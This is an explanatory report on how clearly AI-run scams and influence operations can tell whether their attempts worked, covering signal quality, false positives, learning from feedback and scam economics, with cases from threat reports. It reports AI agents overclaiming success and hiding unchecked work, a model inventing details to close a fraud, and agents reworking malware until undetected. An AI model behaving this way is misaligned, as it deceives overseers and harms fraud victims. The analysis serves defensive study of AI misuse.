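# How clearly AI-run fraud, persuasion and influence operations can tell whether they worked

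## What are AI-run fraud, persuasion and influence operations, and what feedback does each receive?

AI-run fraud, persuasion and influence operations are attempts to take people's money, or to change what they think and do, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does some or all of the work. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made it cheap to write the messages, answer the replies and keep thousands of conversations going at once. These systems can also adjust their next message based on how well the last one worked, but only if they receive some sign of the result. A scam usually provides one, because the money either arrives or does not, while a campaign to shift opinion often has no visible result.

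### Definitions

Fraud is deceiving someone to obtain money or something worth money. Suppose a caller with a synthetic voice poses as a retired teacher's bank, tells her that thieves have reached her savings, and talks her into moving £2,000 to a "safe" account. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth in online fraud losses to scams like this one, in which the victim sends the money herself, known as authorized push payment scams. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a typical scam into three stages: a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs emotion and a "sting" that extracts the money.

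Persuasion is communication meant to change what someone believes, wants or does. It doesn't have to involve lying. An AI system is persuading a voter when it tries to win his support for a new bus tax by answering his objections with accurate figures. A doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking is also persuading.

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert campaign to shift the opinions or behaviour of a population or a chosen group. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines it by the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, typically while hiding who is behind the activity. For example, a mining company's contractor might run 200 social media accounts in the names of invented townspeople, and use them to complain for three months about a water rule that the town council will soon vote on.

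The categories overlap, since scammers have to persuade and influence operations consist largely of attempts at persuasion. They differ in the true outcome, which is the result the operator wants. The fraudster wants £2,000 to reach his account and stay there. The bus campaign wants to change minds and perhaps win votes. The mining company wants a council vote to go its way, and that single vote also depends on the weather, the local paper and the councillors' own views. Hired operators complicate this a little, because they can be paid whether or not anyone's opinion changes. Working advertising or marketing firms ran two of the nine influence operations that Anthropic described.

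An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by operating software and chooses each step without being prompted by a person. It acts, observes what happened and acts again. An attempt is one try at the goal, such as one approach to a victim or one version of a message shown to an audience. A success signal is anything the agent can observe that bears on whether the attempt worked. Much malicious use of AI has no such loop. Anthropic found that an operator in Kenya had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50. A model used this way gets no information about how the posts performed unless the operator reports it.

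### How far such operations are automated in late 2026

In most of the operations described in recent threat reports, people use AI for parts of the job. Workers in a Cambodian scam network used ChatGPT to build personas, translate messages and handle office paperwork, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China that used it for short comments, cartoons and work reports. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that used ChatGPT for translation, editing and reports to superiors, among other things, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026). Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* found that the pro-Russian and pro-Chinese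 inauthentic accounts it analyzed on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, and concluded that they probably use AI to write better posts rather than more of them.

Some newer operations automate more of the work. A romance scam that OpenAI called "semi-automated" used a chatbot for first contact, then passed its targets to a mixture of human workers and automated messages. On a network of fake dating apps, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026, and Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages from the personas. The operators still recruited roughly one real person for every three personas, because video calls and social media follows needed a human. In Bangladesh, a single operator built a pipeline that produced fabricated news in fixed batches and queued the videos on YouTube months ahead. That operation needed little supervision,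 but scheduling so far ahead leaves little room to respond to how recent videos performed.

The strongest claim of autonomy comes from the New York Times. Citing US officials and security researchers, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts and handled every stage of influence campaigns for Iran, China and groups in Israel. They also called the campaigns crude. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, ran about 1,000 working accounts and disputes the description. Its co-founder called the project defensive research and said that the agents had little success in boosting engagement. The same article quotes a Meta report of August 2026 on automated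 systems that "produce, adapt, and distribute content with minimal human intervention". Such systems may adapt content to an audience without using evidence of what worked.

A month after the Times investigation, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and expected mixed teams of people and AI to come first. Some of the apparent conflict between the two accounts comes from their definition of "swarm", which requires agents to keep lasting roles or identities, coordinate, divide up tasks and adapt. Agents that open accounts and post in concert meet part of that definition. Of these requirements, adaptation is the one that depends on a success signal, and it has the least public evidence.

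All of this evidence is partial. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and warns that they are not typical, so they probably overstate how automated the average operation is. But AI companies may also miss some automated operations, because they see mainly what happens on their own systems. The agents in the Times investigation, for example, ran on Chinese open-source models that anyone can download and modify. Fraud statistics do not show how automated operations are either. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (2026) cites a 370% increase in reports to the UK's Report Fraud service that identified AI as an enabler, but that figure could count a scammer who translates one message with a chatbot the same way as an autonomous caller, and victims may simply have become quicker to suspect AI.

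Researchers can describe what fuller automation would look like. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) traces a move from single phishing messages to pipelines that look up a victim's circumstances, imitate personas and sustain conversations across several channels. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether language models will run an advance-fee scam on a marketplace, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive. Because the test involved no people and no money moved, it can show whether a model will go along with the fraud but not how much the fraud would earn.

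### Six properties of a success signal

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, "with sufficient signals", swarms may run millions of small A/B tests and spread the winning messages at machine speed. An A/B test assigns people at random to two versions of a message and compares the results. One espionage group in Anthropic's report had sufficient signals for a different task. Its agents checked whether security products flagged its malicious software, and reworked the software until none did. The results were prompt and definite, and they measured exactly what the group wanted to know. By contrast, *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether AI-driven campaigns move public opinion at all.

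Six properties separate a clear signal from a poor one.

*Validity* is the degree to which the signal tracks the true outcome. Money in a fraudster's account is close to the outcome he wants, though a bank may still take it back. A like on a political post is a proxy metric, which is an easily observed quantity used in place of the outcome. The like may come from someone who already agreed with the post. A false positive is a failed attempt that registers as a success.

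*Noise* is variation that has nothing to do with whether the attempt worked. If 2 people in 100 click on a link on average, an audience of 1,000 will produce about 20 clicks, and luck alone will typically move that number up or down by four or five. A larger audience makes noise smaller relative to the total, but it doesn't improve validity, because even a million likes show only that people liked a post, not that it persuaded them.

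*Delay* is the time between the attempt and the signal. A reply can come within seconds, while a council vote may be months away. In the meantime, the agent must either sit idle or continue without feedback. A longer wait also gives other events more time to affect the result.

*Attribution* means working out which action caused the outcome. First, an operator may not know which of his own actions mattered. Posts that one Russia-linked operation generated in a single batch drew anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, and OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. An agent that credited the wording would have learned the wrong lesson. The second and deeper problem is estimating the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the attempt. This is easy for the bank scam, since the teacher would hardly have sent £2,000 to a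 stranger of her own accord. It is harder for the bus-tax voter, who might have changed his mind anyway after talking to his sister or waiting forty minutes for a bus.

The *cost of observing* a signal includes money, effort and the risk of discovery. A fraudster sees a payment arrive in the course of the crime. To learn what townspeople think about the water rule, the mining company's contractor would have to pay for a survey, which would leave a trail to a covert operation.

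*Exposure to manipulation* is how easily other people can fake or distort the signal. Scambaiters, who pose as victims to waste a scammer's time or gather intelligence, send replies that look like progress. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* models a scammer who uses noisy cues to update, with each message, a belief about whether the other party is a real victim. The Cambodian network in OpenAI's July report told victims to send screenshots of their transfers as proof of payment, which are much easier to forge than a bank balance. On social media, the operator's own supplier may fake the signal. Anthropic found that a Turkish company sold an election-manipulation platform, aimed at Malaysia, with dashboards that counted likes and views from the platform's own fake accounts.

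The table below rates four signals from the point of view of an operator who wants to learn from them. A takedown is the removal of an account, page or site by the platform or authority that controls it. The ratings are first impressions, and evidence may overturn several of them.

| Signal | Validity | Noise | Delay | Attribution | Cost of observing | Exposure to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
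| Received payment | High, if the money stays | Low | Minutes to days | Clear that the scam caused it; less clear which message did | Very low | Low |
| Survey answer | Medium: a stated view, not an action | High for one person, lower for a large sample | Days to weeks | Good only with a randomly chosen comparison group | High | Medium: careless or automated respondents |
| Like | Low for a changed mind | High | Seconds to hours | Poor | Very low | High |
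| Takedown | High for an account's survival, low for influence | Low | Hours to months | Poor where the platform gives no reason | Very low | Medium: opponents can file false reports |

Likes arrive faster than payments and are just as cheap to collect, but they are otherwise worse feedback. Speed and low cost matter most to a system that needs many results quickly, which helps explain why engagement (the views, clicks, likes, shares, replies and follows that a platform records) so often stands in for influence. Survey answers are a closer measure of whether people changed their minds, but surveys cost too much to run after every message. A takedown is fairly definite evidence about the account but gives almost no information about the audience, since a fake local resident's account may last a year without persuading anyone.

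## What does an agent gain from knowing which attempts worked?

An agent that never learns which of its attempts worked can still succeed if it makes enough of them. Suppose each approach to a possible victim has a 1% chance of working, and no approach affects any other. One approach fails with probability 0.99, two in a row fail with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. For any chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

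1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The formula doesn't include whether the agent knows which attempts worked, because the money reaches the account whether or not the agent checks the balance.

### When attempts are not independent

Repeated attempts on the same target usually aren't independent. A scam might work 2% of the time on half of all companies and never on the other half, because their payment systems block it. Its average success rate is 1%. If attempts were independent, 300 of them on one randomly chosen company would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, but the actual chance is about 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that when some targets are harder than others, putting the average into the formula always overestimates the chance that at least one of several attempts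 succeeds. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024 that solves competition maths problems in 27% of tries on average. With independent tries, ten per problem would solve 96% of the problems, but they solve only 61% because the model almost never gets 44 of the 128 problems right.

Attempts on 300 different strangers avoid this difficulty if the strangers are drawn at random, because then only the average matters. But the attempts can still fail together. If every victim has to pay into the same account, for example, all later attempts fail once the bank freezes it.

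### Stopping, selecting and learning

A signal of success lets the agent stop once an attempt has worked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the budget is 300 attempts, an agent that needs one success will make about 95 attempts on average if it can recognise the first success, and all 300 if it can't. In a covert operation, making fewer attempts also means fewer chances of discovery. Iyengar measured a smaller saving on programming problems, 5–25% of the budget, but the models never solved most of those problems, so they had no success to stop at.

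When an agent produces many candidates but can use only one, such as twenty slogans for a single poster, it needs to be able to tell which are good. Bay and Yearick examined records of a small model that had answered each of 500 maths problems 256 times. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but it was the most common answer for only 45%. Picking the most common answer, with no outside check, therefore lost about half of the right answers the model had found.

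An agent can use what it learns from past attempts to raise p, its success rate. Raising it from 1% to 2% doubles the expected number of victims in every later batch, and cuts the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from about 300 to about 150. Learning needs a better signal than the other uses do, because the agent has to work out what made the successful attempts different.

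### What false positives do

If an agent makes 1,000 attempts with a success rate p of 1%, 10 succeed and 990 fail. A signal that flags every success and 5% of the failures would flag the 10 successes and about 50 failures, so only about 17% of the flagged attempts would be real successes. If the signal flagged only 0.1% of the failures, it would flag about one, and the share would rise to about 91%.

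The 5% signal performs badly here because successes are so rare, even though it is right about 95% of the time. If 10% of 1,000 attempts worked, the same signal would flag 100 successes and 45 failures, so 69% of its flags would be correct.

Iyengar derives how this affects an agent that stops at its first flagged attempt. The agent's chance of ending with a real success is the chance that the signal flags at least one attempt, multiplied by the share of flagged attempts that really succeeded. More attempts raise only the chance of a flag. The formula gives the following results for the example.

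| Failures wrongly flagged | Flagged attempts that are real | Real success within 100 attempts | Real success within 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 61% | 88% |
| 1% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

In the bottom row, the agent stops after about 17 attempts on average, and five times out of six it has achieved nothing. A larger budget doesn't help. Failing to notice a success does less damage when attempts take few resources, because the agent can keep trying.

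Researchers first worked through this problem in computer programming. In 2024 many hoped that weak models could match strong ones by rewriting a program until it passed a set of tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) checked programs that had passed the ordinary tests against a much larger hidden set. Some failed, and the weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single try by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited tries. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for weak models with high penalties. Problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

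Iyengar later found that the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because stronger models make fewer mistakes but the ones they make are harder to catch. A signal that worked well for one agent may therefore work worse for a more capable one.

Collecting more judgments helps only if the judgments differ. In the data that Iyengar used, eight language models judged maths answers, and for a third of the wrong answers, at least six of them judged the answer correct. Using the majority of nine judgments rather than a single one made almost no difference on those problems, though it added as much as 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions.

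An agent's own report is often a poor signal too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents in simulated customer service. In airline and retail tasks, the agents claimed success in 45–48% of the cases where they had failed. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%, though one such setting isn't enough to show that the checking made the difference. Language models judging conversations from all three kinds of task scored at most 0.65 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, because they tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files. When agents had not opened every file, they hid or denied this in 80.4% of their final reports. A fraudster who can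 see money arrive in a bank account doesn't depend on such reports.

### Learning from a signal that is often wrong

An agent can learn from a signal of success even if that signal is useless for deciding when to stop. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, in *Rate or Fate?*. In their analysis, the outcome depends on the share of successes that earn a reward minus the share of failures that do. If the difference is positive, the model improves. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. They found the same turning point when they deliberately corrupted the rewards used to train a small model to write programs.

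The 5% signal passes this test easily, with a difference of 95 percentage points, even though five out of six of its flags are false. Putting the example's numbers into their equation suggests that learning would start at about 40% of the speed that a perfect signal allows. Learning is still possible because false flags fall on good and bad approaches almost equally. A script that works 2% of the time would collect about 69 flags per 1,000 attempts, against about 60 for one that works 1% of the time. The better script would collect more flags over many attempts, but luck could easily hide so small a gap in a single batch of 1,000.

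This reasoning assumes that the errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model's score on a maths test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. When a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

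The same distinction resolves much of a dispute over how harmful wrong labels are. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training data in earlier work that was supposed to be all wrong contained many correct answers. Models trained on answers that really were wrong did 8–10% worse than models trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi point out that these wrong answers were not random, because they came from the model's own mistakes.

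For a scammer, the effect of scambaiters depends on which scripts they reply to. Replying to every script equally often slows an agent's learning. If they reply mostly to one script, an agent that treats replies as success will shift towards that script, even if no real victim ever falls for it. This is an inference from maths and programming tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents with faulty checks on long practical tasks, let alone on fraud.

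Many agents learn without retraining by writing themselves notes about what happened. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether notes written after bad luck lead to worse choices. In 256 invented tasks, the records showed that one of two tools was clearly more reliable. A scripted run used the better tool and failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from the failure. A new session of the same model, with the full records in view, then chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the note was irrelevant. The effect was clear in six of the eleven models and small or absent in the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The better tools worked at least 80% of the time, whereas a good scam script might fail 99 times in 100, giving an agent many more chances to draw the wrong lesson.

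Notes can also make past attempts look more successful than they were. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* that agents that grade their own past work overrate wrong answers and then reuse them. The damage was limited in their main test, on database queries, where an agent with self-graded notes got 54.0% right and an agent with no notes got 52.4%. Correcting the inflated grades raised the score to 56.9%. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that agents got worse with experience when tasks arrived in random order or when they were already doing well.

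### Does an unreliable agent need verification to do harm?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents still fail often in practice despite rising test scores. Such agents can still do substantial damage without checking their work when the harm adds up over many targets. If an agent approaches 10,000 people and 1% of them pay £2,000 each, the victims lose £200,000 in total, whether or not the agent finds out who paid.

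In this case, a signal changes how well the operator directs his effort. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) treats choosing victims as a problem of telling promising targets from hopeless ones. Pursuing someone who never pays takes time, and as potential victims become rarer, the share of them that a scammer can profitably attack drops sharply. This would explain the absurd stories in many scam emails, which put off everyone except the most gullible, the people worth a scammer's time.

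AI reduces a fraudster's need for feedback by making conversations cheaper, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a conversation with a target costs £30 in wages, and 1% of targets pay £2,000. The average conversation earns £20, so the scam loses money. Now suppose an early cue identifies everyone who would pay, but also wrongly selects 5% of the rest. If the scammer talks only to the people selected, 17% of them pay, and the average conversation earns about £336. This is the same error rate that made the signal useless for stopping. But if an AI agent can hold the conversation for £1, the scam makes money without any cue, and it becomes profitable to approach people who were once not worth the trouble.

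The claim that agents need verification is stronger for tasks with many steps. If a long scam has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all 20 only 36% of the time. If it can notice each failed step and try once more, with the same chance of success, the completion rate rises to 95%. Victims who have become suspicious may not allow a second try, so the real gain is probably smaller. Even so, an agent running a scam by conversation has to read the replies to know how the current attempt is going and continue it, though it can do this without knowing whether earlier attempts brought in money.

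Economists have a way to sort these cases by how separate contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions to a public good sometimes add up, but sometimes only the smallest counts, as with the lowest section of a flood wall, and sometimes only the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied similar categories to system reliability. The table below extends these categories to the goals of fraud and influence.

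| Goal | What counts | Can harm occur without a success signal? | What a signal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking £2,000 each from many people | The total | Yes | Better targets and scripts |
| Getting one company to make one large transfer | The best attempt | Yes, because the transfer completes the crime | A reason to stop |
| Finding one password that works, for later use | The best attempt | Hardly: the agent must know which one works | The ability to use the password |
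| Completing a scam with many steps | The weakest step | Less often | A chance to repair mistakes |
| Winning a council vote | The total, once it reaches a majority | Yes | Knowing which councillors still need persuading |

An agent may therefore need only one success without needing to confirm it. Confirmation is essential when the next step depends on knowing which attempt worked, as with the password. The espionage group in Anthropic's report needed confirmation because it had to know which version of its malicious software went undetected.

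Changing opinion across a large population is mostly an additive goal, although an election turns the total into a win or a loss. In an electorate of five million, a campaign that moved one voter in a thousand would gain 5,000 votes, enough to decide a close race. A survey of 1,000 people could not detect a shift that small, so neither the operator nor an opponent could tell from it whether the campaign had worked.

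## How clearly does a payment tell a fraudster what worked?

Fraudsters have better records of their results than the authorities do, because they can check their own accounts, while the authorities rely on victims' reports. In 2025, the Internet Crime Complaint Center, the US government's main office for reports of online crime, received reports of $20.877 billion in losses, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints with an AI-related label accounted for $893 million of that. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, told Congress that consumers had reported $15.9 billion in losses, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The two totals can't simply be added, because the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies. Both leave out losses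 that victims never report.

The money in that account is strong evidence that a particular person paid. It is weaker evidence of why.

### From first contact to the last payment

Many people see a scam's first message, fewer reply and very few pay, and the operator can observe something at each stage. The semi-automated romance scam that OpenAI exposed in February 2026 under the name "Date Bait" shows the whole sequence.

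It started with paid social media adverts for a fake dating service, aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts linked to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a tracking link and a promo code. Links and codes like these can connect a new contact to the advert or chat that brought him in.

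On Telegram, human workers and automated messages kept up the flirtation and steered the man to a fake dating platform. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of paid tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit, with each payment larger than the last. Finally, the scammers invented a fee to try to collect one big sum, which they called the "kill". Once a victim had sent as much as he could, they apparently blocked him and marked the case closed.

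The network had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each target, his status, the staff assigned to him and a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of what they could take from him at the end. It also tracked the performance of its lead generation, reception and supervision teams. OpenAI judged that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

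The "kill" value is a forecast, not a sign that the scam worked. It helps the scammers decide where to spend their time, but they can learn from it only by comparing it with what the victim eventually paid.

| Stage | Signal | What the signal shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | A click or reply | The message got someone's attention | Curious people, scambaiters and automated link checkers respond too |
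| Private channel | The target moves to Telegram | The target is willing to continue | Moving costs the target nothing |
| Small payment | A modest sum arrives | The target can pay and accepts the story so far | The sum may not cover the cost of the conversation |
| Large payment | A large sum arrives | The scam has nearly reached its goal | A bank may freeze or reverse the transfer |

The later signals are closer to the true outcome, but rarer and slower to arrive. Suppose one advert brings 100 men to Telegram and two of them pay, while another brings 40 men and four of them pay. An operator who counts contacts will put his money into the first advert. If he can trace each payment back to an advert, he will prefer the second, although six payments are far too few to be sure it is better.

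Early contact with a target can bring in little money, as the FBI's complaint figures show. Phishing and spoofing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender, drew 191,561 complaints in 2025, more than any other category, but only about 1% of reported losses. Investment fraud drew 72,984 complaints and 41% of reported losses. The average loss was about $1,100 per phishing or spoofing complaint and $118,500 per investment fraud complaint. Some of this gap may come from how complaints are sorted, since a phishing email can be the first step in a crime recorded under another heading.

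### When a payment isn't yet a success

Herley counts an attack as a failure if the attacker can't move the money irreversibly. A stolen banking password, for example, is worth nothing to a thief if the bank can reverse the transfers.

An FBI team asks banks to freeze accounts that have received money from fraud. In 2025 it handled 3,574 cases of transfers within the United States, with losses of $833 million, and $507 million (61%) of that was frozen, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. The team takes only cases that meet its criteria, and the average case involved about $233,000. The frozen money equals about 3% of the $17.7 billion that victims reported losing to all cyber-enabled fraud that year. A payment is therefore a less reliable sign of success when it is a large bank transfer that the victim reports quickly, because the money may well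 be frozen. Most other payments probably have little chance of being frozen.

A freeze also corrects the signal fairly soon, because the fraudster finds he can't withdraw the money. An agent that counted a success as soon as the balance rose would log a false positive. One that counted only money it could still use later would avoid this error but would wait longer for each result.

How long a fraudster waits to find out whether he will keep the money depends on how the victim pays. A cardholder can dispute a charge weeks later, but no bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer. Bank payments accounted for the largest total losses reported to the FTC in 2025, followed by cryptocurrency, while credit cards were the most common payment method, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. If a bank repays the victim out of its own funds,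 the fraudster keeps what he took, so the repayment doesn't change what he learns.

Banks can also cause the opposite error by making a successful deception look like a failure. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, interviewed an 85-year-old retired physician whom a real scammer had recently persuaded to send money. His bank declined the transaction, so the scammer received nothing. An agent that learned only from payments would lower its rating of a script that had persuaded the victim.

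In long investment scams, a victim's first deposit may bring in less than the scammers soon pay out. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied "romance-baiting", in which scammers spend weeks building a relationship before steering the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. It found that scammers often let victims make real withdrawals early on to build trust. The scammers' profit depends on later deposits, and on the "taxes" and fees that, according to the FBI, they charge when a victim tries to withdraw everything.

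### Which part of the scam earned the money?

Suppose a scammer and a widower exchange 600 messages over six weeks, and then the widower sends £5,000. He may have decided on the fourth day, when the scammer remembered his daughter's exam, or on the last evening, after an argument with his son. The scammer has only one result from which to work out which of the 600 messages mattered. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

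Division of labour makes it harder to tell from a payment what worked. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around romance-baiting operations, most of them low-level workers who had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. They then handed promising victims to senior colleagues, who extracted the money. A senior scammer might have a high success rate because he is unusually skilled or because he gets the best-prepared victims.

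The delay also limits how often an operation can learn. If each victim takes six weeks to pay, a team that waits for results before revising its script can revise it only eight or nine times a year. It can try several scripts at once, but by the time the money arrives, banks may have changed their checks and news reports may have made people wary of the story.

Operators partly get around this by using earlier signals. Workers in the scam compounds asked about a target's job, family and investment experience in the first few conversations, and dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. Tracking each team separately, as the "Date Bait" network did, can also show where targets drop out. If half of them stop replying just after the first request for money, that request is a likely cause. But such measures can reward the wrong behaviour. A reception team judged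 on how long people chat might pass on lonely men who have no money to invest.

Even a payment that arrives within minutes may depend more on the victim than on the method. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, ten language models each played both a dishonest marketplace seller and the buyer, who had one of four characters. When the seller went along with the scam, three of the characters paid in 87–92% of conversations. The fourth, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person, paid in 21%. If an agent happened to try one script mostly on trusting buyers and another mostly on guarded ones, the first would look far better even if the two were equally good.

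In the same experiment, the link between one tactic and payment was unusually clear. One model, Kimi K3, invented a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer, and the buyer paid every time. But the researcher had written that character to accept a phone number as reassurance, and a fraudster has no such description of what will convince a real victim.

For this reason, payments may be more useful for choosing victims than for improving scripts. Someone who has paid once has shown that he has money and can be deceived, so a scammer can profit from a list of past victims without knowing what persuaded them. The FBI warns that criminals approach fraud victims again with offers to recover their losses. OpenAI found a network doing this with at least six fake law firms, and some of the firms' material impersonated the FBI's complaint center.

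Variation in payment size also adds noise. Suppose one script brings in twenty payments of £500, and another brings in five payments of £500 and one of £60,000. The second earned over six times as much, but £60,000 of that came from a single victim, who may just have been rich. An FTC official told Congress that reports of losses of $100,000 or more had risen sharply. The more a scam's income depends on a few such victims, the less a month's takings show about how well the script works.

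### The cost of people who never pay

Payments are also rare, so learning from them takes a lot of effort. Herley uses a simple model of this effort to argue that scam emails tell absurd stories because they put off people who would never pay.

In the model, a scammer faces N people, of whom a share d would pay if he pursued them. Each of those brings a net gain G, and pursuing anyone else costs C. If he pursues a fraction t of the people who would pay and a fraction f of those who wouldn't, his expected profit is

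N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

If the scammer pursues everyone, t and f both equal 1, and he profits only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If 1 person in 100 would pay, the gain from each must therefore be more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. Otherwise he has to be selective, and because he can't tell who will pay, he will pass over some people who would have.

Herley gives an example in which the scammer can tell a likely payer from an unlikely one 90% of the time. If 1 in 10 people would pay and the gain is nine times the cost, the scammer does best by pursuing about 82% of those who would pay and 18% of the rest. But if pursuing everyone in even the most promising 1% of the population would be unprofitable, he can pursue only about 5% of those who would pay.

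To select targets well, a scammer needs to know how common victims are and what they look like, which he can learn only by finding some. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would pay, each attempt costs $20 and the scammer has $10,000. He can make 500 attempts, and there is about a 60% chance that none of them succeeds. If they all fail, he has no good way to tell whether he was unlucky or the scam is hopeless. Herley estimates that training a very accurate selection method might take hundreds of victims. At these rates, finding 200 would cost about $4 million, before subtracting what they paid. Herley calls this a Catch-22 because the scammer must already select targets well to find the victims he needs to learn from.

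Cheap AI weakens the argument considerably. The 1,200 conversations in *I Do Intend to Deliver* cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each, even though the researcher paid for both sides. At that price, $10,000 would buy more than 650,000 conversations. If 1 person in 1,000 paid, the scammer would have more than 650 victims, enough to earn money and to learn from.

The comparison makes AI look a little better than it is, because the conversations that ended in payment typically took only three turns. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in 2024 and 2025 that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to AI models. Herley also points out that getting money out of stolen accounts requires people to move it, and a cheaper chatbot doesn't remove that cost.

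Scambaiters use the same model against the scammer by posing as victims, which lowers the share of apparent prospects who will pay. In one of Herley's examples, reducing that share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the number of people the scammer defrauds by a factor of 45. Where victims are already very rare, a further tenfold reduction cuts that number by a factor of 3,500. But reducing the share tenfold would take nine fake prospects for every real one, far more than volunteers could supply by hand.

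AI might supply them. *Agentic AI Will Industrialize Financial Scams. Are Banks Ready?* (Wesselink, Narendra and colleagues, 2026), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) article, advises banks to create fake customers who attract scammers and extract information from them. *Game of Phones* (2026) describes AI scambaiters, tested only in simulation, that are designed to waste phone scammers' time rather than to be believable victims. The researchers think tactics that work on these baiters would probably fail on real people.

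Scambaiters can mislead an agent that learns from replies, but they rarely send money, so an agent that counts only payments as success is much harder to fool. They can still waste its time, but with AI a wasted conversation takes less effort for both scammers and scambaiters, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

### What experiments on AI-run scams have measured

The best-known measurement of how rarely mass scam or sales messages pay off predates language models. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) took control of part of a network of infected computers that was sending spam, and redirected the links in its pharmacy adverts to a harmless copy of the shop that took no payments. Almost 350 million emails led to about 10,500 visits and 28 attempts to buy. Only about 1 visitor in 375 tried to buy, so even a visit was a weak sign of a sale.

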